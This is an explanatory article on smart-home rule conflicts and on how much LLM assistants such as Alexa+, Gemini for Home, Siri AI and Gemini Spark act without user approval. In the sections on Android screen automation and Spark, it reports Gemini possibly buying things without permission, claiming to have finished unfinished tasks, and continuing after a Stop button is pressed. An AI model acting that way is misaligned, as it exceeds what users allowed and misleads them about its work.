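The house stands empty for nearly three hours with an open window and no alarm, although every rule worked as written. The airing rule was written on the assumption that only people open windows, which was true until somebody installed the motor. The arming rule can't correct the mistake because it runs only when the last person leaves, which happened at one o'clock. Products differ in which of these steps they allow. Google added the ability to arm and disarm security systems to its automations in May 2026, according to Android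 Central's *Google Home rolls out a hassle-free automation update*.

The household could add a condition so that the airing rule runs only if someone is home. That helps as long as the platform correctly detects who is home, but it may not. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026), a paper on detecting conflicts between rules, describes an apartment where a robot vacuum cleans on a schedule. When the vacuum crosses the entrance hall, it sets off the motion sensor. One rule treats motion there as a sign that someone is home, and another unlocks the front door when someone is home during the day. The vacuum's movement therefore unlocks the door while everyone is out.

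*Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) calls it covert triggering when one rule sets off another in this way. Rules can also trigger each other in a loop. Marghalani and colleagues give the example of a heater that warms a room until a motorised window opens, which cools the room until the heater comes back on. A rule can also disable another without controlling any of its devices. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes a burglar alarm that responds to an opening door only when the home is in sleep mode. A second rule sets the home to away mode when the user leaves. If the user leaves for a night shift, this takes the home out of sleep mode, and the alarm no longer protects the people asleep inside.

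Google advises users to avoid conflicting automations, such as one rule that turns the lights off at six and another that turns them on at six. Anyone can spot that conflict by reading the two rules, but reading the rules doesn't help much in the vacuum case, because nothing in them shows that the vacuum's route passes the sensor.

### How well can software find or avoid these errors?

Marghalani and colleagues tried to supply that missing knowledge. Their system stores the home as a graph that links devices, rooms, physical effects and rules. One link records that the vacuum's movement sets off the hall sensor. The software can follow the links from the vacuum to the sensor, to the presence setting and to the lock, and show the resident the whole path. It proposes a repair but changes nothing until a person approves.

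They tested it on 203 rules from 70 apartments in a smart building. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the real conflicts and raises few false alarms. A language model scored 0.59 without the graph, 0.79 with it, and 0.95 with both the graph and a few worked examples. The examples barely helped the model without the graph, which suggests that it lacked information about the home more than skill in interpreting rules.

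The system's developers ran this controlled test, and the scores measure how well it detected conflicts, not how often such conflicts occur in ordinary homes. The method also depends on an accurate graph. Marghalani and colleagues mention a security camera that loses power because an energy-saving rule turns off its smart plug at night. To detect that, somebody or something has to record which plug the camera is in and update the record when a resident moves it.

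Residents can also cause problems that the rules themselves don't reveal. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) simulated a smart home from 2018 to 2023, with rules that took a set of safety policies into account, and counted how often the home broke those policies. When language models played the residents and behaved less predictably, violations of every policy became more likely, though by varying amounts. Violations peaked in January, so a test during a mild month could have made the home look safer than it was. Nobody knows how closely a language model's behaviour matches that of a real family, so the fact that violations became more likely is more informative than the size of the increase.

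Language models also make mistakes when they write the rules. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test by researchers at the appliance manufacturer Midea and several universities, gave 13 models 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, carried out 95.3% of simple commands correctly, but it got only 70.7% of the 150 automation tasks right in the better of two test setups and 64% in the other. GPT-5.4 scored 65.3% and 49.3% on the automation tasks. The benchmark did not test the models inside Google's or Amazon's products, and newer models may do better.

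The gap matters because users can notice one kind of mistake much sooner than the other. If an assistant turns on the wrong lamp, the person who asked is there to see it. A wrong rule may do nothing until the first frost or the next holiday. Google's review step gives users a chance to catch the mistake earlier if they read the rule's conditions as carefully as the summary, but it can't be expected to reveal a conflict with an older rule.

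Other errors are easier for software to find. *Empirical evaluation of LLMs in predicting fixes of Configuration bugs* (2025) lists bad syntax, mismatched triggers and inconsistent definitions of a device's state among the causes of faulty automations. In Home Assistant, the stored state of an open door sensor is "on", so a rule triggered by the state "open" never runs. *SmartHomeSecure* (2026) inserted configuration errors into 100 Home Assistant files. With three of the four language models tested, its system detected the errors in all 100 files. With the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two OpenAI models tested, it missed them in 12. None of the repairs introduced a new error.

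These results are encouraging for anyone whose automation won't load, but they have little bearing on the window and the alarm, where both rules are valid, so a syntax checker would pass them.

### Who is acting when a rule runs?

In July 2021, Amazon's *Our Vision* (2021) reported that Alexa initiated one in four smart-home interactions. By 2022 the share was over 30%, and more than 300 million smart-home devices were connected to Alexa, according to Amazon (2022). Amazon also reported that year that nearly 90% of daily Routines started without the customer saying anything.

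None of these figures gives the share of households that use automations. A few enthusiasts with dozens of lights could account for a large part of the interactions. The figures are also Amazon's own estimates, and they predate Alexa+.

Amazon counts both Hunches and Routines as "initiated by Alexa." If a parent sets the children's bedroom lights to come on at seven every morning, each activation can count as Alexa's initiative, even though the parent chose the lights, the time and the days. The rule starts without help and may run for years, but it makes no choices and is in that respect less autonomous than a robot vacuum.

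Hunches give the software more discretion than Help me create or camera triggers do. Once a customer switches on automatic actions, the software chooses which lamp to turn off and when, without a rule from the customer specifying either. With Help me create, the model's discretion ends when the user saves the draft. With a camera trigger, the model only has to detect, for example, whether a raccoon has appeared, and the user has already chosen what happens next. All three are far more constrained than an agent, which could choose a different response each time.

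Google notes that an automation made with Help me create may affect every device in the home and everyone who lives there. The person who saves it in effect agrees for the others, although members with the right access can check afterwards what ran.

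## What can Alexa+ and Gemini for Home do from a single request?

Alexa+ and Gemini for Home can work out several steps from one spoken sentence, without anyone having to write or approve a rule first. Amazon and Google built these assistants on language models for their speakers and smart displays. A person can ask for a restaurant table and a message to the friend who is coming, or for every light to be turned off except those in the office. Both assistants are replacing older ones that people used mainly for simple jobs, so they also have to do those jobs, such as setting a timer, at least as well as before.

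### From matching phrases to interpreting them

The older Alexa converted speech to text, assigned the text to one of a fixed set of intents, such as "turn on a device", and filled in the details, such as which device. Developers who wanted to add a service had to anticipate the phrases people would use. According to *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, developers now offer their service through an API, an interface that other software can call, and Alexa's language models interpret the wording.

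Alexa+ can adjust the lights, the thermostat and the blinds from a single request, where the old Alexa needed three separate commands, according to Daniel Wroclawski's Consumer Reports review, *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*. Wroclawski, who got access to Alexa+ in October 2025, used to have to say "turn on the kitchen sink light", but can now also say "the light over the sink". When he remarks that it's really damp in the bathroom, Alexa+ turns on the exhaust fan.

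When the old Alexa couldn't match a phrase, it did nothing, and it often told Wroclawski's five-year-old that it wasn't sure how to help. A language model can nearly always find some interpretation, so a misunderstanding is more likely to end in a wrong action. Its responses are also less consistent. 9to5Google's *Gemini for Home voice assistant starts rolling out in Early Access* reports that Google described the model as "non-deterministic" at launch and warned that the same question might get two different answers. People may welcome that variation when they ask for dinner ideas, but they want a light switch to do the same thing every time.

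### How Alexa+ books lunch

Amazon gives the example of someone who asks Alexa+ to reserve lunch at a favourite restaurant and share the plan with a friend. Luu Tran, an engineer who worked on Alexa+, explained how the system handles requests in a talk, of which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, posted an automatically generated transcript. Applied to the lunch, the steps would run roughly like this:

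1. The speaker hears "Alexa". Before the next word, the system starts loading the device's time zone and information from the account.
2. A language model picks an "expert", Amazon's name for a group of systems, APIs and instructions that handles one type of task. Here it needs the one for restaurant bookings.
3. The model picks one of the functions that this expert offers, such as finding a free table.
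4. It fills in the values the function needs: the restaurant, the day, the time and the number of people. Some come from the sentence, and "favourite restaurant" has to come from what Alexa+ remembers about the customer.
5. The system calls the partner's service, for example OpenTable, and gets a confirmation back.
6. The model uses the confirmed details in a second call, which sends the text message, and Alexa+ tells the customer what it has done.

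Tran thinks choosing the expert is probably the hardest and most important step, because the system can hardly recover from a wrong choice later. The right choice isn't always obvious, since a request that begins "let me know when" might belong to the notifications, reminders or calendar expert.

Amazon's software sends each request to whichever model suits it, including Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Tran says a language model would be overkill for "Alexa, stop".

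In February 2025, Amazon announced that when a company has no API for what a customer wants, Alexa+ would use the company's website as a person does. In Amazon's example, a customer has a broken oven, and Alexa+ would go to Thumbtack, a service for finding tradespeople, log in, arrange the repair and report back when it had finished (Amazon, 2025). Amazon updated that description in July 2026 but kept this part in the future tense. Wroclawski found Thumbtack among the partner services in the Alexa app in late 2025, but a ready-made connection to a partner is much easier to build than an assistant that can navigate any website.

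One request can also keep Alexa+ working for weeks. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, has a golden retriever called Daisy, and someone comes to feed her while the family is at work. Rupanagudi asked Alexa to send a message on any day when Daisy hadn't eaten by noon. To do that, the system must know which dog Daisy is, find the right camera, check every day for a cream-coloured retriever eating, and send a notification if it doesn't see one. It would also send the notification if Daisy had eaten but the camera was facing the wrong way.

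### What has Amazon released so far?

Amazon has announced much more than customers can currently use. *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026), published by Amazon in July, introduces a toolkit that lets appliance makers connect functions Alexa couldn't previously control. In Amazon's example, a parent says that a child's soccer jersey needs a deep clean but is labeled cold wash only. Alexa+ goes through the washing machine's 30 options and selects a cold-water enzyme cycle with an extra rinse and a low spin.

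Amazon is also adopting MCP so that companies that already run an MCP server can bring their tools to Alexa+ without rewriting them. Amazon Wallet lets customers pay a partner with the card or account they already use at Amazon.

All these ways of connecting products were in preview in July, so a new washing machine bought then might not support the laundry advice feature. Bosch, Whirlpool, iRobot and Yale Home were among the first brands to use the appliance toolkit. Priceline, Lyft and Virgin Atlantic were among the companies due to start building with MCP later in the year, and Fandango and Taskrabbit planned to use Amazon Wallet.

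In January 2026, Amazon announced early access to Alexa+ on some Samsung televisions from that month, and said that people would be able to order coffee from a Bosch espresso machine by voice later in the year. Rao (2026), in *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features*, reported that some upgrades for Fire TV, Amazon's television system, would arrive in November and others not until 2027. In October, Wilmot (2026), in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, reported that Echo speakers could book holidays through a collaboration with the travel company eDreams ODIGEO.

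As of 21 July 2026, Alexa+ was open to all customers in the United States and Canada and in early access in Brazil, Mexico, the UK, Germany, Austria, France, Italy and Spain. Amazon notes that features vary by region. In the United States, Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month but is free with Prime, and Rao reports that all Fire TV users there have had it free since August. Japan joined the early-access countries in October. After early access, Alexa+ will cost 3,000 yen a month there, with no extra charge for Prime members, according to a Japanese report of the launch event, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026).

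It is hard to say how much people use Alexa+ because the figures come from Amazon. Amazon (2026) claims that "hundreds of millions of customers" use the new Alexa experiences and talk to Alexa two to three times as much as before. In July it reported that customers who upgrade use their smart-home devices nearly 50% more in the first month and set up twice as many Routines. The first-month increase may partly reflect people trying out new features, and some people may talk to Alexa more because they have to repeat commands.

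"Experiences" may also cover more than speakers. Amazon says that Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in its shopping app and website, had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, October 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*). That year presumably includes an earlier version, since *Amazon just added 100+ new ways to use Alexa for Shopping* (Tom's Guide) dates the assistant's launch to May 2026. Neither figure shows how many households control their homes with Alexa+.

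### How Gemini for Home has changed since its launch

Google began offering the Gemini for Home voice assistant in late October 2025 to American users who signed up for early access. It was still in early access on 25 November 2026. Unlike Alexa+, it has grown mainly by handling more combinations of household commands.

| Function | At launch, October 2025 | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several device actions in one command | On certain devices; complex commands for lights, cameras and thermostats | More device functions, such as oven temperature and humidity |
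| Media and device actions in one command | No | Yes, since September |
| Follow-up questions | Yes, after saying "Hey Google" again | Also without it, for a few seconds after an answer |
| Gemini Live | Open-ended conversation | Also timers, reminders and device control, arriving gradually |
| A command that fits several devices | Might guess | More likely to ask, for example "Which bedroom?" |
| Availability | United States, in English | 20 countries and ten languages, as listed in August |

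At launch, Google emphasised Gemini for Home's ability to handle commands with exceptions, such as turning off all the lights except those in the office. Gemini could also infer a location. If someone upstairs said they were about to cook and wanted the lights by the stove, it would turn on the kitchen lights downstairs. But it couldn't yet combine different types of action, such as creating a calendar event, turning on the kitchen lights and playing music.

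Google eased that limit slowly. In May 2026 it moved the assistant to a newer model, Gemini 3.1, so that people could, for example, add paella ingredients to one list and cross the spices off another in a single sentence. Android Authority's *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (2026) reports that even an ordinary request like "Turn off the lights and stop the music" didn't work until September.

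Gemini Live is a separate mode for longer conversations. After saying "Hey Google, let's chat," a person can interrupt or change the subject without repeating the wake phrase. Google's late-November update will let people switch off a lamp during such a conversation. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that the update would reach subscribers over the following weeks, so some may not have it yet.

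Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists device control, music, timers, calendars and follow-up questions as free. Gemini Live requires a Google Home Premium subscription, and only the more expensive Advanced plan lets people search their camera history by voice or hear a daily summary of what the cameras recorded.

Switching to Gemini for Home is permanent and applies to everyone in the household. People can keep the old Google Assistant by not switching, but Google plans to retire it from smart-home devices in August 2027.

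### What happened when people used them?

Wroclawski tried Alexa+ at home with his family for several weeks, with these results:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find a local Italian restaurant and book a table through OpenTable | Worked |
| Order an Uber | Got both the pick-up and the destination address wrong |
| Add an event on the first and third Tuesday of every month | Worked |
| Turn on the backyard lights if a camera detects motion in the middle of the night | Created a routine for 10 pm to 6 am |
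| Open a motorised kitchen curtain | Didn't recognise the curtain at first; worked weeks later |
| Recall a recipe from an uploaded photo | Worked, then failed two weeks later until he prompted it further |
| Say when a snowstorm would arrive | Named the wrong day |

The Uber failure is the most revealing. When Wroclawski asked Alexa+ for his home address, it gave the right one. So the system had understood the request, chosen the right service and stored the right address, but still sent the wrong one, a mistake at the fourth step in Tran's sequence. A wrong address is also harder to notice than a refusal, because the customer hears that a car is on its way.

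Alexa+ automatically set "the middle of the night" for the backyard lights as 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Wroclawski was happy with those hours, but someone who takes the dog out at 10:30 p.m. might not be.

He found Alexa+ much better than its predecessor, especially at controlling the home and understanding his son. His review shows what kinds of mistake occur but not how common they are, because it covers one household with an early version and doesn't count how often each command worked. Users still had complaints a year later. Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, published in October 2026, summarises users' reports of delays, memory lapses and inconsistent answers but includes no new test. It concludes that Alexa+ can adequately handle many household tasks.

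At the end of October, Diaz (2026) wrote in *Gemini acting funny?* that Gemini for Home had struggled recently. Two weeks later, Keverenge (2026) wrote in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* that turning off the bedroom lights, setting a timer and seeing who is at the door had become "recurring headaches" in Google's smart home. By late November she saw signs of improvement, and some users were warming to the assistant because it responded faster. These are journalists' impressions, and they are consistent with the long list of fixes Google has published.

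### Why did simple commands become less dependable?

The old assistants could turn on a lamp by matching one familiar phrase. A language model has to get several choices right in a row, and Tran points out that the errors add up. If a command takes four choices and the model gets each right 98% of the time, it will get all four right only about 92% of the time.

The model can also make errors when it is given too little or too much information about the home. With too little, it may try to turn on a lamp that doesn't exist, or play music as if a house with five speakers had 67. Amazon's engineers found that adding a list of the household's lamps helped with "turn on the lights" but made the model worse at playing music. They also kept adding examples to its instructions to fix individual bugs, until the examples reduced accuracy. They then deleted many of the examples and redesigned the functions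 to make the purpose of each one clearer to the model. Tran says that solving a problem in one area created another elsewhere.

Speed was the other difficulty. A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens, and Tran says that writing a token takes far longer than reading one. Models often make better choices if they write out their reasoning first, but users don't want to wait for that when they ask for a light. Amazon therefore uses written reasoning during development and leaves it out of the working product. It also stores the results of processing instructions that never change. The biggest gain came from merging small functions into larger ones, so that the system runs the model fewer times.

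Amazon also saves time by sending the same request to two models, a small, fast one and a slower, more accurate one. The system starts acting on the fast model's answer, then discards that work and starts again if the slower model's answer differs. Tran stresses that this is acceptable only for steps that are harmless or reversible. For example, the system could look up available tables based on the fast model's answer, but it shouldn't book one.

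Tran gave no error rates from before or after these changes, so it's hard to tell how much they helped. Google's release notes at least date its repairs. Google (2026) lists these among others:

- In March it limited "turn off all lights" to the home the speaker is in, which matters to people who have two homes in their account. It also stopped "turn off the kitchen" from affecting anything except lights.
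- The same month it fixed recurring alarms and the snooze command. In May it fixed a fault that confused morning and evening when people set an alarm.
- It made everyday smart-home commands up to 40% faster in March, and in April it cut up to another 1.5 seconds from commands for lights and plugs. Some people must have been waiting longer than that for a lamp.

Android Authority reported another fix for setting alarms in September. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026), the first November update corrected rare errors in the sleep timer for music. The second fixed a fault that could make Gemini lose track of which lights it had just turned off, so that "turn them back on" failed, and another that made it reply that nothing was playing when someone told it to stop the music.

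Some of these were probably old faults that took time to find. But alarms needed attention in March, May and September, which suggests Google has the same balloon problem as Amazon. The margin for error is also small. Even with Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on simple commands in SMH-Bench's simulated homes, a household that gives ten commands a day would see a failure about every other day.

### What can they do without asking?

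Both assistants generally carry out an ordinary device command at once. A hint can be enough, as when Alexa+ turned on the fan without Wroclawski telling it to. If Gemini asks "Which bedroom?" to identify the right light, it turns the light off once the user answers, without asking for further confirmation.

Alexa+ also makes suggestions without being asked. It may suggest leaving early because of traffic, or mention that a gift the customer wanted is on sale. In a video Amazon showed at the talk, it detects that a children's birthday party clashes with picking up a grandmother from the airport and asks whether to book her a ride. The customer has to say yes before Alexa+ books anything. Hunches don't need this approval if the customer has turned on automatic actions.

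Customers usually take part in choosing a purchase. Atom Tickets plans to let people pick a film, a showing and their seats by voice, and Alexa+ would complete the purchase "when they are ready". Customers would be much less involved in the oven repair, where Amazon says they would have "no need to supervise or intervene". That would make them close to observers on Feng and colleagues' scale. In its description, Amazon doesn't say whether the customer would see the price before Alexa+ accepted it. Alexa for Shopping can already automate routine purchases, and American customers can tell it to skip a delivery or change how often deliveries come.

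Google's list of Gemini for Home's main features includes no purchases or bookings, so it has less opportunity than Alexa+ to spend a user's money. For example, Google suggests the request "Remind me to make a brunch reservation one month before Mother's Day". Gemini sets the reminder, but the user still has to make the reservation.

Locks need more care than lamps because a speaker near an open window can pick up voices from outside. Google's examples for Gemini include locking the front door and checking whether the doors are locked, but not unlocking them. Its help page for the voice assistant doesn't mention a PIN or any other check for locks. In November Google also began a public preview of a digital key that lets people open compatible locks with an Android phone.

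Some limits depend on who is speaking. By default, Gemini filters its answers on sensitive topics for guests, and children whose voices it recognises always get filtered answers. The people who manage a Google home decide whether guests and children can ask about the camera recordings. Tran said Amazon checks what goes into its models and what comes out, but didn't list what these checks block.

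## What can phone and cloud assistants do while the user is away?

A phone assistant can reach its owner's messages, photos and food-delivery apps, which a kitchen speaker usually can't. An assistant that runs on a company's servers can keep working when the phone is off. Either could in principle complete a task while the user is in a meeting or asleep. In practice they often stop just before the last step, leaving a food order unplaced or a reply unsent.

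### Two ways into an app

An assistant can act inside an app in two ways. The app's developer can declare actions in advance for the assistant to choose from. Otherwise, the assistant can use screen automation, which means reading the app's screen and tapping and typing as a person would.

On Android phones, a system called AppFunctions lets developers write functions and describe them in ordinary language so that an assistant can find and run them. Google compares the system to MCP, except that the functions run on the phone instead of a server. If the owner of a Samsung Galaxy S26 says "Show me pictures of my cat from Samsung Gallery", Gemini picks the matching function and displays the photos in the Gemini app, and the owner can then text them to a friend. The system was still small in May 2026, when Google was testing it privately with apps such as KakaoTalk, a Korean messenger, and counted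 25 apps with tasks that it could already run.

Apple's older system, App Intents, lets developers offer an app's actions to the Shortcuts app and the iPhone's search. For Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, Apple added App Schemas, a fixed set of templates for common actions such as sending a message or creating a calendar event. At a developer Q&A in June, Apple (2026) confirmed that an app must adopt one of these templates to work with Siri AI. Developers can still give an unusual action a set phrase that users must remember, much as with the old Siri.

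Developers soon noticed what the templates leave out. In a thread on Apple's forum, *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a developer writing as zulfishah asked what would happen to an app whose actions include creating tags and adding them to contacts. A reply pointed to a hiking app that Apple uses as a teaching example. None of the templates describes a trail, so a hiker can't ask Siri AI to compare two routes, and the app's developer can't fix that. As a workaround, one participant suggested building an agent into the app and letting Siri send it instructions as if they were text messages, but nobody in the thread had tried this.

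Shopping and food apps can use a general template for searching. If a customer says "order me a bicycle" and names a marketplace app, Siri opens that app's search function. This saves a few taps, but the customer still has to choose the bicycle and place the order.

Apple argues that the fixed list gives people the same behaviour in every messaging app and lets Apple handle the phrasing in many languages itself. The list also lets Siri ask for confirmation where it is needed, such as before sending money or deleting a shared calendar event. This is an advantage because an assistant that can call any function a developer writes has to infer from the description which functions are risky.

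Screen automation requires no work from developers, so it can reach apps whose makers never planned for an assistant, and some of those makers object. If an app has no declared action for a request, the assistant usually can't do the job, and the user finds out immediately. But an assistant that misreads a screen may tap the wrong button, order the wrong quantity or report that it has finished when it hasn't. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists all three among Gemini's possible mistakes. Declared actions remove the risk of mistaking one button for another, but they don't prevent every error. Alexa+ had a proper connection to Uber when it sent the wrong addresses.

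Gemini uses a ready-made connection to an app if there is one, and offers to set it up if the user hasn't. It operates the screen only when no such connection exists.

### How Gemini orders a pizza

Google announced screen automation for Gemini in February 2026, for the Galaxy S26 and Pixel 10 phones. For example, a user can hold down the power button of a Galaxy S26 and say "Order pizza for delivery". Gemini may ask what kind, and may show a plan for the user to confirm. It then opens the delivery app in a separate virtual window, so the user can keep using the phone. According to Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), this window also keeps Gemini from accessing the rest of the phone.

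The app runs on the phone, but Google's servers send the instructions for where to scroll, tap and type, as Li explains in *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits*. The phone therefore has to stay on and connected, even if its owner isn't looking at it.

The user can watch a live view of the window, take over, or stop the task. Gemini may hand over control when the app wants a password or payment details. It is also meant to ask before it messages a driver or changes the delivery address. When the basket is ready, the user gets the notification "I've prepared your order. Complete it in the DoorDash app". The user then has to open the app and place the order. If the notification arrives at 6:00 and the user doesn't see it until 6:45, the pizza will still be in the basket, not yet ordered.

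Assistants are designed to stop before payment, but this isn't guaranteed. Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and holds users responsible for what it does, including unexpected purchases. Part of the risk probably comes from operating apps through the screen. With a declared action, the software around the model can block a specific function, such as paying. On a screen, "Place order" is just another button, so something has to recognise that tapping it, unlike the earlier taps, spends money.

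Google also tells users that monitoring a task is the most important protection, and that they should watch especially closely when a mistake could be a problem. This is sensible advice, but following it removes much of the benefit, because someone who watches Gemini fill a basket saves some tapping but hardly any time.

When the feature began to reach Galaxy S26 phones in March 2026, it worked with six apps: Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Grubhub, Uber Eats and Starbucks. Li gives these daily limits, which depended on the user's subscription:

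| Plan | Price per month | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 5 |
| Google AI Plus | $7.99 | 12 |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | 20 |
| Google AI Ultra | $249.99 | 120 |

The free limit of five requests a day would not trouble many people, since it is enough for a coffee, a lunch and a ride home. The other restrictions matter more. At the end of June, the feature was still in beta, worked only in English and was open only to adults in the United States and South Korea. In South Korea, it was available only on the Galaxy S26.

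Google had announced a much wider range of tasks in May. *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* (Brooks, 2026) describes Gemini reserving a bike in a spin class, filling a shopping basket from a grocery list in a notes app, and searching Expedia for a tour for six people similar to one in a travel brochure the user has photographed. Google planned to introduce these features in stages from the summer, starting with the latest Galaxy and Pixel phones, and to bring them to watches, cars, glasses and laptops later in the year. For all of these tasks, Gemini still starts only when someone tells it to and leaves the final confirmation to the user.

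### Siri AI and the phone in the other room

Siri AI is better at finding information than at carrying out tasks. Apple (2026) announced it in June for iOS 27 and its other new operating systems, as a beta, initially in English. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos, for example to find a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Apple calls this personal context. It can also use what is on the screen, which Apple calls onscreen awareness. If a friend texts about a potluck dinner, the user can discuss with Siri what to bring and then have it add a recipe to the Notes app.

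Among iPhones, Siri AI works only on the iPhone 15 Pro and models from the iPhone 16 onwards. Apple said Siri AI would not initially be available on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, or on any device in China.

Siri AI can carry out several steps in a row, but only while its user is there and talking to it. In Tom's Guide's *Apple’s Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+ on Apple HomeView*, published in November, the site's editor, Mark Spoonauer, asked Siri on his iPhone to find a message in which his daughter had mentioned earrings as a gift, and it did. It also succeeded when he asked for restaurants near Bryant Park in New York with at least four stars and lunch for under $50, and for a message listing each one's address and best dish. But it couldn't book an Uber or work on a complex task in the background.

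The limits are more obvious on HomeView, Apple's new smart display. One of Spoonauer's colleagues ordered a pizza through Uber Eats on Amazon's Echo Show 8, but when he tried the same on HomeView, Siri offered to make a phone call. Apple's templates may be part of the reason, because the search template only takes customers into a food app, where they have to place the order themselves.

HomeView also depends on a phone. Spoonauer cites an Engadget review which found that Siri AI becomes less capable when the owner's iPhone is out of range, giving general answers instead of personal ones. According to Apple, the index of personal content and the set of available app actions work entirely on the device, which protects privacy and would explain why the display's answers are less personal without the phone. When the owner takes the iPhone to work, the assistant at home probably loses many of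 its abilities. The Apple Watch also needs a compatible iPhone nearby. The HomePod speaker doesn't have Siri AI, though the set phrases that developers created for the old Siri still work there.

Another reviewer, Joanna Stern, found that Siri on HomeView struggled with household tasks that took several steps. Once it would not open her front door even though it had recognised her face, which is annoying but safer than opening the door to a stranger. On the new Apple TV, which also has Siri AI, *Tom's Guide* asked for the Audrey Hepburn film set in Rome and got a list of Christmas films without her. All these are single attempts by reviewers, reported in a column arguing that Apple has fallen behind, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

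### Gemini Spark, an agent that works with the phone off

Gemini Spark runs on Google's servers, so it can keep working after its user closes their laptop and locks their phone. Google announced it on 19 May 2026 in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), alongside Daily Brief, a simpler agent that prepares a personalised summary each morning. Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you* (2026) reported that a few testers would get Spark that week and American subscribers to Google AI Ultra would get it a week later.

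According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), Ultra subscribers in most countries and American subscribers to the much cheaper Pro plan could use Spark from mid-July. In late August, it was still unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Pro subscribers in Australia can also use it, according to Google's announcement for that country, *Introducing Gemini Spark*.

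In October, Google moved Spark into the main Gemini chat (Li, 2026, *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*). It now appears there as "Task", so some people may be using Spark without knowing its name.

A run can start with a request, which people can also speak through Gemini Live. It can also start without one. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes three kinds of trigger:

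- A time, such as seven every morning, when Spark goes through the user's emails, calendar and files and suggests what to do first.
- An incoming email that matches a filter. If the user's manager writes with something to do, Spark can work on it and draft a reply.
- News on a topic. When someone announces a new food pop-up in the user's city, Spark can email the details and suggest a time to go.

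These look like home automation triggers, but Spark works out the steps each time it runs. The user has therefore approved when it acts and what it should achieve, but not the actions it takes.

A Spark user can have up to 50 active schedules and 15 tasks running at once. A schedule that comes due while 15 tasks are running doesn't run at all. Start times are approximate, and Google advises against using Spark to buy tickets the moment they go on sale. Schedules stay in the time zone where the user created them, so a 7 a.m. briefing set up in New York arrives at 4 a.m. if the user travels to Los Angeles.

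A single task runs for as long as it needs, and scheduled tasks can continue for days or weeks, according to Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*. People without a subscription can use a more limited feature called Scheduled Actions, which repeats a request at set times. Playtech's *Google schimbă din nou numele funcțiilor Gemini*, a Romanian report from October, gives a limit of ten active scheduled actions and says Google was still extending the feature to all free accounts. Gemini prepares each result in the hour before it is due, so a weather forecast may be slightly old when it arrives.

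### What Spark can finish on its own

Spark can use Chrome on the user's own computer to visit every site where the user is signed in, but the computer has to stay awake. It can also use a browser on Google's servers, which keeps working when the computer is off. If a site requires a sign-in there, the task stops until the user takes over. The remote browser then saves the sign-in details for later sessions, so the same site may not interrupt Spark the next time.

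Spark can also connect directly to other services. Google added Canva, Instacart and OpenTable on 1 July, and Dropbox and Zillow a few days later. Since late June, users have been able to connect other services by giving Spark the address of an MCP server. On a Mac, Spark can also work with local files. Google's *Gemini Spark updates* gives the example of sorting all the PDFs in the Downloads folder.

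Google has Gemini Spark ask for approval before most actions that affect other people or cost money. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark is designed to ask before it sends a message, changes the user's data, buys something or submits a web form. It also asks before every browsing task and before it edits a document the user shares with others. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is mostly an approver.

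Spark's approval steps limit what it can do overnight. Suppose an airline emails at two in the morning that a flight is delayed. Spark can read the email, check the calendar, find a later connection and draft a message to the hotel. If the approval steps work, the new booking and the message will still be waiting for approval when the traveller wakes at seven, and the seat may be gone by then. In Google's own version of this example, Spark notifies the user and proposes a new itinerary, which fairly describes what it can do while the user is asleep.

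Spark is most independent with jobs that need no further decision, such as news digests and research summaries. The worst outcome with these is usually a poor summary that somebody has to check. Spark can also make more serious mistakes. Google warns that a user who is offline may not be able to stop a scheduled task from doing something unintended, and recommends against scheduling sensitive jobs.

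Even a user who is present has to press the right button to cancel a task in Spark. The "Stop" button in Chrome's side panel ends only the browsing. Spark then tries to continue the task, and may open the remote browser or switch to another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a different "Stop" button, in Spark's own text box. Someone who sees Spark filling in the wrong form and presses the first button could easily believe they had cancelled the whole task.

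### The agents of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, sell agents that have similar rules for when to ask for approval but run in different places. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It used a browser on a virtual computer on OpenAI's servers, so the user's laptop could be off. Users started a task with a request and could schedule it to repeat once it was finished. The agent was designed to ask before consequential steps such as purchases, to hand over the browser when a site required a password, and to refuse some tasks, including bank transfers.

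Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025. The extension works in the user's own browser, on sites where they are already signed in, and at launch it asked before buying, publishing or sharing personal data. In January 2026 Anthropic added Cowork, which lets Claude do longer jobs with files in a folder the user chooses, such as turning receipts into a spreadsheet. Cowork initially needed the desktop app to stay open, so users had to leave their laptop open when they stepped away.

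Both companies revise these products often, so the launch versions show the design more reliably than the current limits. People who host their own agent, such as the open-source OpenClaw, decide where it has to stop.
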